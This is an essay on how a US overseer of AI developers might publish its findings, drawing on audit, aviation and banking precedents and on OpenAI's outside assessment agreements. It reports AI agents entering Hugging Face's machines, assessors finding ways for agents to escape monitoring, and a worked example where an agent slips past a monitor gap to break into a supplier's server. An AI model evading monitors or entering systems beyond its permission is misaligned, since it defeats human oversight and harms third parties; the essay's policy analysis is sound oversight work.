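Congress could give an overseer of AI developers a bank examiner's access and still let the public learn more than a bank's depositors do. American auditing, aviation and central banking already have partial versions of this arrangement. OpenAI is also trying out some possible terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces the company's agreements with four outside research groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The groups have no legal powers, so their terms are a guide to what a developer will accept voluntarily.

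### Publishing a fault unless the company fixes it

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. One part of each report covers mistakes in particular audits, and the board publishes it without naming the clients. Another part criticises the firm's quality controls, such as staff training and supervision, and stays secret for 12 months. If the firm convinces the board within that time that it has addressed the criticisms, they stay secret permanently. Otherwise the board publishes them, though the firm can first ask the SEC to review the decision.

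The board has been slow to use this power. It issued the report on its 2007 inspection of Deloitte in May 2008, so Deloitte had until May 2009 to satisfy the board. The board did not publish the criticisms until October 2011, its first such publication about one of the four largest firms. Investors then learned that inspectors had found Deloitte's auditors too ready to accept what clients' managers told them, but the audits were four or five years old. In 2013 the board published criticisms of PwC from its 2008 and 2009 inspections.

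Publication does seem to hurt audit firms. The accounting researcher Albert Nagy found in 2014 that they tended to lose market share after the board released its criticisms of their quality controls, which gives other firms a reason to fix the problems the board finds. But outsiders never see the criticisms that firms did address, so they can't tell whether the board accepts weak fixes. Some people at KPMG also cheated to get better inspection results. They got the board's confidential lists of upcoming inspections from its current and former employees, and improved the audit files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019, partly over this. An AI developer that knew which tests were coming could cheat in a similar way.

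A deadline should discourage frankness less than publishing everything would. In the earlier example of the bank with a bad property loan, hiding the problem cost $6.5 million on average when the agency published what its examiners found. With the same figures, a developer that owned up to a fault would pay $4 million if it met the deadline and $10 million if it didn't. If the probability of missing the deadline is *p*, owning up costs an average of 4 + 6*p* million dollars, which is less than the cost of hiding the fault as long as *p* is below about 42%.

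So the developer still has a reason to hide the faults it least knows how to fix, and some of those may be the most dangerous. To make it admit a fault it was certain not to fix by the deadline, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million, just as it would if the overseer published everything.

Twelve months is also too long for AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines six days after the security team opened its incident. An overseer could set the deadline based on the fault, with a few days for an unguarded server and several months for a flawed training method. That would give officials discretion over when the public learns of a problem, and companies would lobby for extensions. Publishing the number of extensions each year would at least show whether an overseer granted them freely.

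Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to supervise private AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not influence the conclusions.

### Publishing after a serious incident

A deadline rule doesn't help if the harm comes before the deadline. The law already requires a published review when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough money. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, publishes sooner, usually with a preliminary report within about 30 days. It releases its evidence later, before or along with its conclusions on the cause.

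Pilots and airlines still have some protection. The board can't release a cockpit recording, though it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript, and people suing for damages can't use its final report as evidence. That seems a better compromise than hiding the whole investigation, because it protects the most sensitive material and lets everyone read the conclusion.

Under ARI's plan, a developer's incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt a special examination, and Brundage and colleagues also want serious incidents to trigger new reviews. Congress could add automatic publication. For example, it could require a preliminary public report 30 days after any unauthorised entry by a developer's AI into someone else's computers, and a full one after six months. Neither the company nor the overseer could then choose not to publish an embarrassing case. Companies would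 argue about whether an entry was unauthorised, but that is easier to settle than whether a model is dangerous.

Without such a rule, the public may have to wait for a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a lawsuit, the state chooses facts that help its case, and the company has an incentive to dispute them. An independent review could at least count incidents using the same definition for every developer.

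### Findings without names, and secrets that expire

The Federal Reserve publishes how many supervisory findings are outstanding at the banks it oversees, without naming the banks. If similar totals were published for AI developers, readers could often work out each company's share, because there are only a few developers. Descriptions of what went wrong would be safer to publish and probably more useful. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the accounts. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

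An AI version might report, without naming the developer, that agents had reached the internet through a server meant only to supply software packages. Every developer could then check its own servers. Leaving out the name suits near misses, but once an outside victim has announced a break-in, readers would guess the company, and customers choosing between developers need the name anyway.

Secrecy could also end on a fixed date, and most AI secrets would need far less than the 25 years in the banking proposals. Some evidence on how a shorter limit affects frankness comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Federal Reserve began to release them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice dissent. Stephen Hansen, Michael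 McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but they found that members prepared better too, and judged this effect to be stronger.

Five years is several generations of AI models, so most of a company's commercial secrets would be worthless by then. Instructions for making a pathogen would still be dangerous, so a release rule would need a permanent exception for them. The overseer could release details of an ordinary security hole much sooner, once everyone affected had fixed it.

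### Saying what the examiners could not check

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. An AI examiner could do the same with little risk to confidentiality, because naming a system she wasn't able to test needn't reveal anything about it. Knowing that a test wasn't completed can matter a great deal. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

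Outside evaluators already do some of this. METR said in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that it hadn't assessed whether the model follows its intended goals and constraints, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

Publication terms differ between agreements. In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo got better terms in November. Its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because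 it is unfavourable, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. But Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because a developer may use such a model for months before releasing it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

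Modest evidence suggests that stating the gaps can help to close them. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that deeper access let it bound risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. A company that wants a report without caveats therefore has a reason to grant more access. The danger is boilerplate, which began to appear in bank enforcement orders after the agencies started publishing them. A list of 40 untested items is nearly useless unless the examiner identifies the few that worry her.

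### Inspecting on the company's premises

The breach of the OCC's email is a strong argument against letting an overseer keep copies of model weights. In the METR and Redwood pilot, each group sent one researcher, who worked under escort and could read internal code on OpenAI-supplied devices that "never left the premises". The researchers found ways for agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes.

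Working this way takes time, and the company controls the building. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A company that owns the devices might also be able to see which files the inspectors open. A law could give the overseer its own locked room and computers inside the building. It could also let inspectors leave whenever they liked and take their notes with them, but not the weights.

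Google and AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, have tried a more technical method. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how both sides first approved the test program, and the hardware proved that the approved program was the one running. AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights of Google's Gemini model then entered a sealed part of Google's computers. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

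The method also protects the test from a developer that might train its model to pass, and it removes one of the best excuses for refusing access. The two sides still have to agree separately on what to publish. AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

### Staff who speak to assessors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

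KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the reasons three former employees say OpenAI gave for firing them. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it. All three thought the reasons were pretexts. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

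OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. An internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included continued work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI alleged a further breach of trust without saying whether it had told the researchers what the breach was. He expects people to speak less freely whatever the truth is.

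Outsiders can't settle this from press statements. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings to cut METR off. That hadn't happened by mid-November, when OpenAI signed METR and three other groups, but OpenAI said METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Existing law would probably not settle it either. The bank whistleblower statute protects an employee who takes a possible violation to a government agency, but METR is a private organisation. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who take serious concerns to state or federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't mention outside assessors. Congress could extend protection to conversations with approved assessors by treating them as authorised, as long as no weights or files change hands.

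Congress could also copy the burden of proof in the bank statute, which requires an employee to show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to show a judge its evidence, in private if necessary. But an employee who was leaking secrets could use the protection to delay her dismissal, and companies already worry that assessors will carry secrets to rivals.

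The November agreements leave much of the control with OpenAI. Apollo can speak freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wants to report her own manager is unlikely to use that route. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for such work exist yet.

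### Who checks the overseer

If an overseer can delay a publication or accept a weak fix, someone else has to be able to read its files. An inspector general is the obvious choice, since the Federal Reserve's inspector general read everything on Silicon Valley Bank and published a critical account. But the position is less secure than it was. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

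Legislators could receive confidential briefings that name the companies, but such briefings have worked badly when legislators had to attend without staff. After a secret briefing on electronic surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. He couldn't evaluate what he had heard because the rules barred him from consulting his staff. Most legislators would have the same problem with a briefing on AI, so a committee would need a few expert staff with clearance to attend.

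Outside researchers could check the overseer's record over a longer period. The Census Bureau lets approved researchers use confidential data in secure rooms after they take an oath of secrecy, and its staff review the results before releasing them. Most studies of bank supervision come from economists inside the agencies, and a similar arrangement there would let outside researchers test the findings. An AI overseer could give researchers access to its closed cases in a similar way, provided that it judged applications by their methods and couldn't veto a conclusion it disliked.

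### One finding, from discovery to release

Suppose a developer claims in its public safety report that an automatic monitor checks every action its AI agents take. On 12 January an engineer notices that the monitor ignores any agent that another agent has started, and he records this as a minor fault. On 2 March an examiner working in the company's office finds his note. She samples 2,000 actions and finds that the monitor missed 600 of them, or 30%. She gives the company 14 days to correct its safety report and 90 days to get the miss rate below 1%.

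On 20 April an agent gets through the gap and breaks into a supplier's server. The company discovers the break-in four days later. On 31 May the examiner takes a new sample of 2,000 actions. The monitor missed 40 of them, or 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so an unlucky sample doesn't explain the failure. The company gets two weeks to point out factual errors before the overseer publishes.

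| Date | Company | Overseer | Legislators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | One engineer knows of the gap | Knows nothing | Know nothing | Reads that the monitor checks everything |
| 2 March | Managers receive the finding | Knows the 30% figure and has the engineer's note | Know nothing | Reads the same claim |
| 16 March | Corrects its safety report | Checks the correction | Learn the company's name and the 30% figure in private | Learns that the monitor misses some actions |
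| 24 April | Discovers the break-in and tells the supplier | Learns of it the same day | Learn of it within a week | Knows nothing unless the supplier announces it |
| 24 May | Answers the overseer's questions | Publishes a preliminary report | Can question the overseer in private | Learns the company's name and what the agent reached |
| 14 June | Is still repairing the monitor | Publishes the unfixed fault | Know the technical details | Learns both figures and what the examiner couldn't test |
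| 24 October | Responds to the full review | Publishes the review | Have the unredacted review | Reads the whole chronology, including the January note, without staff names or the method of attack |
| Five years later | Has probably retired the model | Opens the file | Can compare the file with their briefings | Reads everything except personal details and anything still dangerous |

Under bank-style rules, the public might have kept reading the false claim, and apart from that would have learned only what the company or the supplier chose to announce. If there had been no break-in and the company had passed the second test, the public would have seen the corrected safety report and perhaps an anonymous description of the case in the overseer's annual summary.

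The month after 24 April is the hardest to defend, because other businesses may be using the same agents. The overseer should be able to warn them at once, even if the warning leaks. The October review also has a drawback. It shows that the company had the engineer's note for seven weeks before the examiner found it, so managers elsewhere might tell their engineers to write fewer notes. The examiner could still have found the gap by comparing the agents' logs with the monitor's records, but that would have taken longer, and she would have had to think of doing it.
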